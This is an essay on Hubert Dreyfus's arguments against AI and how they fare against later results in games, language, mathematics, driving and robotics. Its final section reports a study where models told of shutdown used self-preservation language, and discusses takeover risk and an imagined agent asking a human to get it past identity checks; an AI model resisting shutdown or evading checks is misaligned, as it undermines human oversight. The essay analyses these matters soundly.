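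Reinforcement learning works without a trainer. The device tries actions, receives a signal of how good or bad the results are, and adjusts its behavior to do better over time. Dreyfus's example is a device that looks for the shortest route to a point B in a city without needing a map. For each intersection x, it keeps an estimate V(x) of the shortest distance from there to B. If it takes a street of length d to an intersection y, it compares V(x) with d + V(y). Suppose V(x) is 10 blocks, the street is 2 blocks long and V(y) is 6. The new estimate is 8, so the device lowers V(x) and becomes more likely to take that street again. A backgammon program that combined similar ideas with other techniques played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player.

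Dreyfus called this a small step in the right direction, and it fits his view that people learn most skills by trial and error. But a device in everyday life will constantly meet new situations, and it must work out which of their features matter. He compared this to a baseball manager choosing between two pinch hitters. One has a lower batting average than the other overall and against left-handed pitchers, but a higher one in day games. The manager can't work out from more statistics which of these facts should decide the choice.

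A program could record how each feature affects its results, but some features matter only in combination, and thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations. Even a program that could handle that many would need a rule for how satisfying each action is in each situation. Games provide such a rule, but people don't have one for their lives and don't need one, because they can sense how things are going through their needs and emotions.

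These are serious practical difficulties, and Dreyfus presented most of them as practical. He thought people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and duplicate them in hardware, at least for restricted domains. His pessimism rested on limited computer memory and how little anyone knew about the brain.

Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, thinks Dreyfus was still too generous to neural networks. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, he argues that Dreyfus neglected consciousness and the act of understanding, and so became receptive to an approach that reduces intelligence to electrical events. Dreyfus did doubt that the networks of his day would succeed, but his objections concern what a machine can do, and Sharkey is right that he never required one to be conscious.

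### McCarthy, Collins and the case of Madeleine

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of the 1992 edition and a response, under the book's title, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1996). One reviewer was John McCarthy. Although he was the leading defender of AI based on formal logic, he held a view similar to Dreyfus's racetrack argument of 1965: in everyday life people know only some of the facts, and there is no preset limit on which others may be relevant.

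McCarthy's remedy was a more flexible logic, including "nonmonotonic" reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when given new information. For instance, it can infer that a bird flies, then withdraw this when told that the bird is a penguin. McCarthy also wanted programs to reason explicitly about contexts, and allowed that intelligence might need kinds of computation other than logic.

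Dreyfus replied to such proposals in the 1992 introduction that symbolic programs take longer to find the relevant fact as they learn more, while people who know more about a situation find it more easily. He thought rules about which facts to consult were just more facts to search. This is a reasonable challenge to McCarthy, because nonmonotonic logic lets a program use the fact about the penguin but doesn't make it look for that fact. It doesn't prove that the search must fail, and Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible.

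The sociologist Harry Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in the book. He objected above all to the weight Dreyfus gave to the individual body. He argued that a language reflects the bodies of the people who speak it, but someone who can make little use of their own body can still learn it by living among them. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described such a person, Madeleine, who was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her.

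Dreyfus had already answered this example in 1992, after a television program used it against him. He wrote that Madeleine was an expert at talking with people. She also had feelings, and her body had an inside and an outside and could move around in the world. He argued that she could therefore imagine what the books described.

This shows that Madeleine is not a case of intelligence without a body, but it also narrows what Dreyfus can say intelligence needs a body for. If feelings, conversation and imagination are enough, a person can have common sense without ever learning to use a hammer. Collins's objection therefore counts against the strong claim that intelligence needs a body that copes with the world as most human bodies do. Even if he is right, a machine would still have to become a member of a society, which would not be easy.

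### Robots and games without a model of the world

In March 1986, graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory, which had once been hostile to Dreyfus, invited him to explain why AI researchers should read Heidegger. Some researchers there were already trying to do without internal models. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus judged several such projects by how they dealt with the relevance problem, which is how to pick out what matters now without checking everything.

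Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around without planning from a stored description of their surroundings. A robot with such a description must work out what to update whenever something changes. Brooks's robots instead kept consulting their sensors, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself." Dreyfus called this an important advance, and Brooks agreed that Dreyfus was right about how closely people's dealings with the world depend on their bodies.

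But the robots responded only to a few fixed features and did not learn. Dreyfus compared them to ants and concluded that the robots avoided the relevance problem instead of solving it. He contrasted them with what Merleau-Ponty called the "intentional arc", a loop in which experience changes how the world looks to someone and so what they do next. For example, a person who has learned their way around a city recognizes the streets and sees where to turn without consulting a list of facts.

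Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then took on a far larger project, a humanoid robot named Cog that would see, speak and handle objects. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and Dreyfus wrote that it had achieved none of its goals. Dennett replied to him privately that the team had been making progress on all the goals, though more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus answered that students would not have left a project that was making progress.

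That is a poor argument, since students leave projects for many reasons. His other criticism is stronger. Dennett assumed that human intelligence lies on the same scale as an insect's, so any addition to an insect-like robot counts as progress toward a person. The robots' success did not support that assumption.

Philip Agre and David Chapman drew on Heidegger more directly. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented things by their current role for the player, just as "the cup I am drinking from" picks out different cups at different times. When a block in the right role came close, a rule triggered a response such as kicking it. A conventional program would instead track each block as an object with a position and other properties.

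Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood readiness-to-hand better than he had at the time of the talk. Dreyfus had thought of it as a property of a class of objects, equipment, whereas Agre saw that people at work respond to what a thing is for and may not notice the object at all. But Pengi's programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game, and the program could not learn that something new mattered. Dreyfus judged that Pengi too avoided the problem, though he noted that Agre had never claimed to be working toward building a human being.

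### Wheeler and Freeman

The philosopher Michael Wheeler thought that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging from work on robots and embodied thinking. His account in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) combined direct physical interaction between body and surroundings with "action-oriented" representations, which encode only what an agent needs for a particular action, from the agent's own point of view.

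Dreyfus agreed that direct interaction must play a crucial part and that the relevance problem was the right test, but he thought Wheeler failed it. If an agent has many action-oriented representations, something must select the ones that fit the present situation, and making that selection is the relevance problem again. Dreyfus wrote that Wheeler faced the problem but in the end asked readers to trust his "informed intuitions."

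Dreyfus was right that Wheeler had no solution. But he also claimed that all representations are part of the problem, because every attempt to use them had so far failed. Those failures don't rule out that direct interaction might narrow the possibilities to a few before any representation has to be chosen.

Dreyfus put his hopes in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied the sense of smell in rabbits. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and this success strengthens connections between cells in its olfactory bulb. The next time the rabbit meets a similar smell, the whole bulb becomes active and then settles into a stable pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman called such a pattern an "attractor". The rabbit has one for each class of smell that has come to matter to it.

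According to Freeman, the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food, and not its chemistry. He found that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns for all the other smells changed too. A computer memory, by contrast, can store a new item without changing the old ones.

Dreyfus saw this as the intentional arc at work in a brain. The rabbit's past experience has changed its brain so that the carrot directly prompts it to eat, without the rabbit looking up facts about carrots and inferring that this one is food. Freeman also held that the whole set of attractors collapses and re-forms with each sniff, which would let an animal switch to something else that has started to matter. Dreyfus concluded that, on this account, even the fact that anything might be relevant to anything else was no longer a mystery.

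Freeman's work bears on the relevance problem in a way that the robots and Pengi do not, because in his model what matters to the animal changes with experience. But Dreyfus's conclusion goes well beyond Freeman's evidence, which came from the senses of rabbits. A bettor who realizes that a horse's allergy to goldenrod may decide today's race is responding to a kind of situation that has not mattered before. For such cases, Dreyfus only suggested that other attractors in the brain "might well" exert an influence from the margin. He also thought the model needed reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot and eats it.

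Dreyfus did not object to Freeman programming his model on a digital computer, but he ended with a doubt about the body. He argued that what matters to people depends on their needs, size, ways of moving and culture, so a program would also need a model of all these to act intelligently in our world. He thought nobody had any chance of building one. But he did not say how detailed it would have to be, and Madeleine's case suggests that a person can do without much of what it would describe.

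### The first-step fallacy and the singularity

Dreyfus accused Dennett of the "first-step fallacy", which is taking success on an easy first step as proof that one is on the way to the goal. He credited the idea to Bar-Hillel, the logician who had lost hope in machine translation. In 2012 he wrote a history of such fallacies and extended the charge to people who expected a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and go on improving themselves.

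Dreyfus now replaced the tree of 1965 with a hill, which nobody can climb to the sky. He also argued that people who think of themselves as hard-headed materialists imagine turning themselves into information, much as Google digitizes books, because they want to escape aging and death. He recommended accepting that we have bodies and will die, and perhaps even enjoying it. His advice may be good, and his argument may explain why some people find the singularity attractive, but people who are afraid of dying can still make a correct forecast.

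The warning about early success is sound. Simon's 1957 predictions and the plan for Cog are good examples of the mistake. But Dreyfus also claimed there was no reason to think that AI was making progress, or even that it was possible, which doesn't follow. We know that climbing a hill won't get us to the sky because we know about hills and the sky. To show that AI was in the same position, Dreyfus needed separate evidence of an obstacle that its methods could not overcome. His candidate was the relevance problem, but in 2007 he had argued that a program based on Freeman's model might overcome it.

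Dreyfus could still argue that a machine would need something like our body and culture. This argument gives a reason to doubt that a machine will see the world as people do, but a singularity requires only machines that are good enough at designing better machines. He could answer that research also relies on common sense, since he and Stuart had written in 1988 that even theoretical physics takes background skills. He would then have to show that a machine can't acquire those skills without living a human life.

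## Dreyfus's claims after deep learning

Dreyfus died in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When he died, computers had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Most of the harder tests of his 1965 forecasts, in language, mathematics and unfamiliar situations, came later.

### Chess and Go

Simon had predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. On television the next day, Dennett named Dreyfus as someone who had been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said "from the beginning" that computers could in principle play at world-champion level. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked this against the RAND paper. They found that Dreyfus had treated the obstacle to computer chess as only practical,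 but had also listed chess among the "uncomputable" games.

They think Dreyfus reached this conclusion by elimination. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Nobody knows of a mathematical shortcut for chess like the one for nim, a game where players take matches from rows and a short calculation on the row sizes finds a winning move whenever there is one. That left heuristics, which Dreyfus thought could never capture what an expert notices.

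Martin and Williams argue that Deep Blue could use experts' know-how that nobody had put into rules. It stored 700,000 games played by grandmasters. When a position had come up in those games, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and won with, and sometimes it played such a move without searching.

This exposes a gap in Dreyfus's argument, but it probably explains little of Deep Blue's victory. Stored games help mainly in the opening, since later positions rarely repeat. After the opening, Deep Blue relied on very fast search and on criteria its programmers had chosen for evaluating positions. It was a symbolic program, so its victory counts against Dreyfus's claim that heuristic chess programs faced a limit in principle.

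The same methods did badly at Go, which has many more legal moves and for which nobody could write a good formula for judging a position. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It used one neural network to propose moves, another to estimate who was winning, and a search to examine the most promising lines. A 2017 version learned entirely from games against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

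Dreyfus advised leaving the "zeroing in" to people and the "counting out" to machines. AlphaGo does both. Its success supports his thesis that explicit rules are not enough, but his forecast that digital computers would have limited success was wrong.

### Language and ambiguity

In 1965 Dreyfus claimed that translating natural language was beyond the reach of digital computers. Pothos and Widdows (2025) judge in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that most chatbots are now about as competent in language as people are, though it is unclear how much the chatbots understand.

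Bar-Hillel had thought that no imaginable program could tell which kind of pen held the toy box. Researchers later built a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, out of sentences with the same difficulty. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small," it means the suitcase. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that language models had passed 90% accuracy on it by 2019.

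Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were probably right that nobody could write down all the facts such sentences depend on. The networks learned what they needed from text, so nobody had to. This is what one would expect if symbolic programs are not enough, but it counts heavily against the thesis that no digital computer is enough. It also counts against the claim that a body is necessary, since the networks had none, although they learned from the writing of people who did.

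### Mathematical proof

Simon's prediction of an important new theorem also missed its deadline. In 1996, a symbolic program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Simon was therefore about thirty years too early on both chess and mathematics. His other two predictions are harder to judge. The one about music depends on critics' opinions. Most psychological theories still do not take the form of programs, although computer models are common.

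AI contributed to much bigger mathematical results in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026). The forum writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026).

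Dreyfus had predicted only limited success with proofs in areas of mathematics where no mechanical procedure settles every question. In several of these cases, a neural network found the proof and Lean, a symbolic proof checker, verified it. Dreyfus always thought symbolic AI could do this kind of checking.

The mathematical results also bear on Dreyfus's claim that intelligence requires a body. If proving theorems takes background skills, as the Dreyfus brothers thought theoretical physics does, the machines acquired those skills without living a human life. However, a mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided the agents that worked on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

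### Unfamiliar situations and physical skill

A proof has a fixed goal and fixed rules. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is more like Dreyfus's racetrack, where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced the test, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

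In March these scores looked like good evidence for Dreyfus. By November they were evidence against his claim that a digital computer can't cope with a situation nobody has described to it. They do not settle the racetrack argument, because each test environment contains everything that matters for solving it, while the decisive fact in a horse race may be a quarrel from the night before.

The Dreyfus brothers used driving as their example of a bodily skill. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. But on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways, after several had entered an area closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that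 were holding back traffic.

Driverless cars count against the idea that skilled driving takes human needs, emotions or limbs. They don't show that skill needs no body at all, because they have sensors and move through traffic. Dreyfus would have expected failures like the freeway incidents. Nearly any driver understands what police are doing when they hold back traffic, even without having seen it before. The safety figures are compatible with such mistakes because most driving is routine.

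In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though not reliably. The model learned partly from recorded robot movements and partly from images and text. That fits Dreyfus's view that skills come from examples, but each robot was a pair of arms on wheels, and Dreyfus had argued that humanlike intelligence requires a humanlike body.

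### Dreyfus as a forecaster

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh judged Dreyfus's 1965 paper more favorably in an earlier assessment, *AI prediction case study 2*, written for a 2012 conference. They called its predictions "astoundingly prescient" for an outsider and thought Dreyfus had often been right for the right reasons, for instance about ambiguity. In their view, his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes, such as "the boundary may be near". By 2012 computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

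Some of the credit that the assessment gave Dreyfus was too generous even then. It accepted his claim that decent chess programs were a long way off, but Mac Hack was playing in tournaments little more than a year after his paper came out. The case for crediting him has weakened further since 2012, because machines now handle most of the ambiguity that the assessment praised him for identifying. His explanation of why the programs of 1965 failed still looks good, but it has failed as a guide to what later programs would be unable to do.

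A reader of the assessment raised a different objection, that Dreyfus always predicted failure. If 75% of the cases in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" scores 75% without having learned anything. The objection is a little unfair to Dreyfus, who forecast further progress in two of his four areas and later thought neural networks deserved a chance. But it is a good reason not to give him much credit for each year in which AI fell short.

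### Relevance without anything mattering

Some philosophical critics now accept the engineering results but dispute what they mean. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) grants that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what machines would do, and that language models seem to have solved the mechanical side of the relevance problem.

The mechanism is called attention. For each word, or piece of a word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process "pen" in the toy-box story, it multiplies the query for "pen" with the key of each word it can draw on to get a relevance score for that word. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If it could draw on only two words, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The network multiplies each word's value by its weight and passes on the sum. It uses no rule about which words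 matter in stories about toys, so the regress of rules does not arise.

Shakeri objects that nothing matters to the network while it does this. The argument comes from Heidegger. People know they will die, so their choices have stakes, and they care how things turn out. Because they care, they can feel uneasy about a goal they have been given and ask whether to pursue it. A model only reduces a number, and nothing else is at stake for it, so it has no standpoint from which to question its goal. Shakeri's example is a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients and so succeeds by its own measure.

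The last step is doubtful, because a chatbot asked to design such a program may well warn that it would harm patients. Shakeri can answer that the chatbot is repeating what people have written, but then no behavior could count against the claim. Shakeri seems to accept something like this, and offers the argument as an account of what kind of thing a model is, not as an alternative to statistical explanations of its errors.

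*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) cites Dreyfus and traces made-up answers, or "hallucinations", to the absence of care, mood and a lived sense of time. In the authors' view, words in a model relate only to other words, and the model must always produce a next word. A model asked to explain how Galileo influenced Aristotle may write a fluent answer because both names occur near talk of the heavens, even if it gives the right dates when asked for them directly. Researchers can test the authors' prediction that errors will cluster where an answer depends on things like the order of events, the mood of a scene or the use of objects.

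Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence so far is seven examples from GPT-4, a 2023 model, which they chose to illustrate the categories. These examples can't show that errors cluster in those categories and not elsewhere. The argument about the next word is also weak, because "I don't know" is a sequence of words too. They themselves note that training rewards complete answers and penalizes refusals, and developers can change what they reward.

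### Intelligence without a body, and borrowed grounding

Contrary to Dreyfus, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence does not require a body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Language models already predict without a body. The other three require "grounding", meaning that a system's symbols must be connected to something outside them. To have a goal or learn from experience, a system must be able to tell better states from worse ones, and to understand causes it must observe the effects of its actions. Ma and Narayanan argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this. They imagine an agent that has to earn money online. It writes and sells software, compares the returns, and asks a human helper to get it past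 identity checks.

This is a good response to the claim that a machine without a body could not perform well, but not to Shakeri's argument, because Ma and Narayanan classify feeling and the ability to set one's own goals as human properties and leave them out of the definition. They also conceded that AI would probably arise first in embodied form, but that looks less likely after the mathematics of 2026.

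In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models have no grounding of their own and rely on text that people have already grounded. For a person in a given situation, they compare the statements a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources with the statements a reader would take from the model's answer. The model is sound in that situation if the first set contains everything in the second, and any extra statement is a hallucination. Because the model has no access to the world against which its output could be checked, they regard hallucination as built into the design.

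Martin and Williams reach a friendlier conclusion from a similar idea. They see Deep Blue's stored games as an early relative of a language model, because in both cases a machine uses a record of what skilled people did. On this view, Dreyfus could be right that experts can't state what they know but wrong about what machines can do with that knowledge. This is probably the best single explanation of where his forecasts failed, but it doesn't cover the 2017 version of AlphaGo, which used no human games, or the new proofs, which were not in any text. In both cases the machine could check its results against exact rules.

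Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these views:

- If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, errors should cluster in their categories even when researchers match the questions for difficulty and for how often the topic appears in the training text. Rewarding models for admitting ignorance should not remove the pattern.
- If models borrow their grounding, they should do much worse where people have written little and no exact rule can score the result. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the first condition alone is not enough to stop them.
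- If a body matters, a model trained partly on a robot's experience should understand physical situations better than an equally large model trained on text, and more text should not close the gap.

None of these tests would show whether anything matters to a machine. Rapaport (2026) thinks what intelligence "really is" is less important than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. That seems right for forecasting what machines will do.

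### Today's skeptics

Before ChatGPT, the best-known uses of Dreyfus's work were arguments against general AI. Ragnar Fjelland argued in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) that computers cannot have human-like intelligence because they do not grow up in a culture and act in the world. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) used the first-step fallacy to warn that success on narrow tasks need not lead to general intelligence, but did not claim that general AI is impossible.

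In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from about 2025, Bergstrom and West use the same idea to criticize optimism about language models. They are right that past progress doesn't make future progress inevitable. But they also predicted "fundamental limits" and mocked the hope that models which "can't do math yet" would improve, and the models did improve. Their point about rare situations on the road has held up better, as Waymo's trouble on freeways shows.

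By 2026 some writers were presenting Dreyfus as a vindicated prophet. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares the tone of this rediscovery to a conspiracy theory and counters it with Papert's rebuttal of Dreyfus. Schuering and Schmid, by contrast, returned to Dreyfus in *What Can Computers Do Now?* because recent advances had exceeded even optimistic forecasts.

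Other skeptics reach similar conclusions by different routes. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws on law, economics and anthropology as well as AI research to list 23 constraints on general intelligence, and argues that neither larger models nor any single advance can satisfy them all. Bakshi also makes five predictions and states what result would refute each one, which Dreyfus did not do in 1965.

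In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This resembles Dreyfus's point in 1992 that games, unlike life, come with a rule for scoring each action. But they do not conclude from the gap that AI has a fixed limit. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call AI transformative, and think that people and organizations will mostly set the pace of its effects. They also divide tasks differently from Dreyfus, who placed ordinary translation beyond AI's reach.

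### Dangerous without understanding

Some of these writers also use their arguments against fears of AI. In *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, White (2019) reviewed the early forecasts to ask whether such fears were warranted. Shakeri argues that the alignment problem, how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, is a pseudo-problem. In Shakeri's view, a model is equipment, so engineers should calibrate it and a human should make every irreversible decision. Ackermann and Emanuilov told twelve models that they would be shut down. Ten of the twelve used more language of self-preservation when a fictional history of reasoning came before the message. Reminding the models that they have no self or goals reduced this language in most of them. The researchers conclude that the models were echoing what people write about survival.

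That account of the language may be correct, but the behavior could still be harmful. Deep Blue did not need to want to win to beat Kasparov. Ma and Narayanan, who were not writing about risk, say that "an uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. If so, it could also do great damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal. An agent that could run programs and copied what humans say about survival might also copy what they do to survive.

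Shakeri's triage program illustrates the same point. It harms patients because it pursues its goal without caring about them. If machines have no standpoint from which to question their goals, there is more reason to worry about which goals people give them. Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can follow what the machine is doing and stop it in time.

The relevance problem is a better reason to doubt an AI takeover than the absence of care. A system that could not tell which facts matter outside games and proofs would be bad at gaining power over people, who do not follow fixed rules. But this argument depends on what machines can do, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly that can change.
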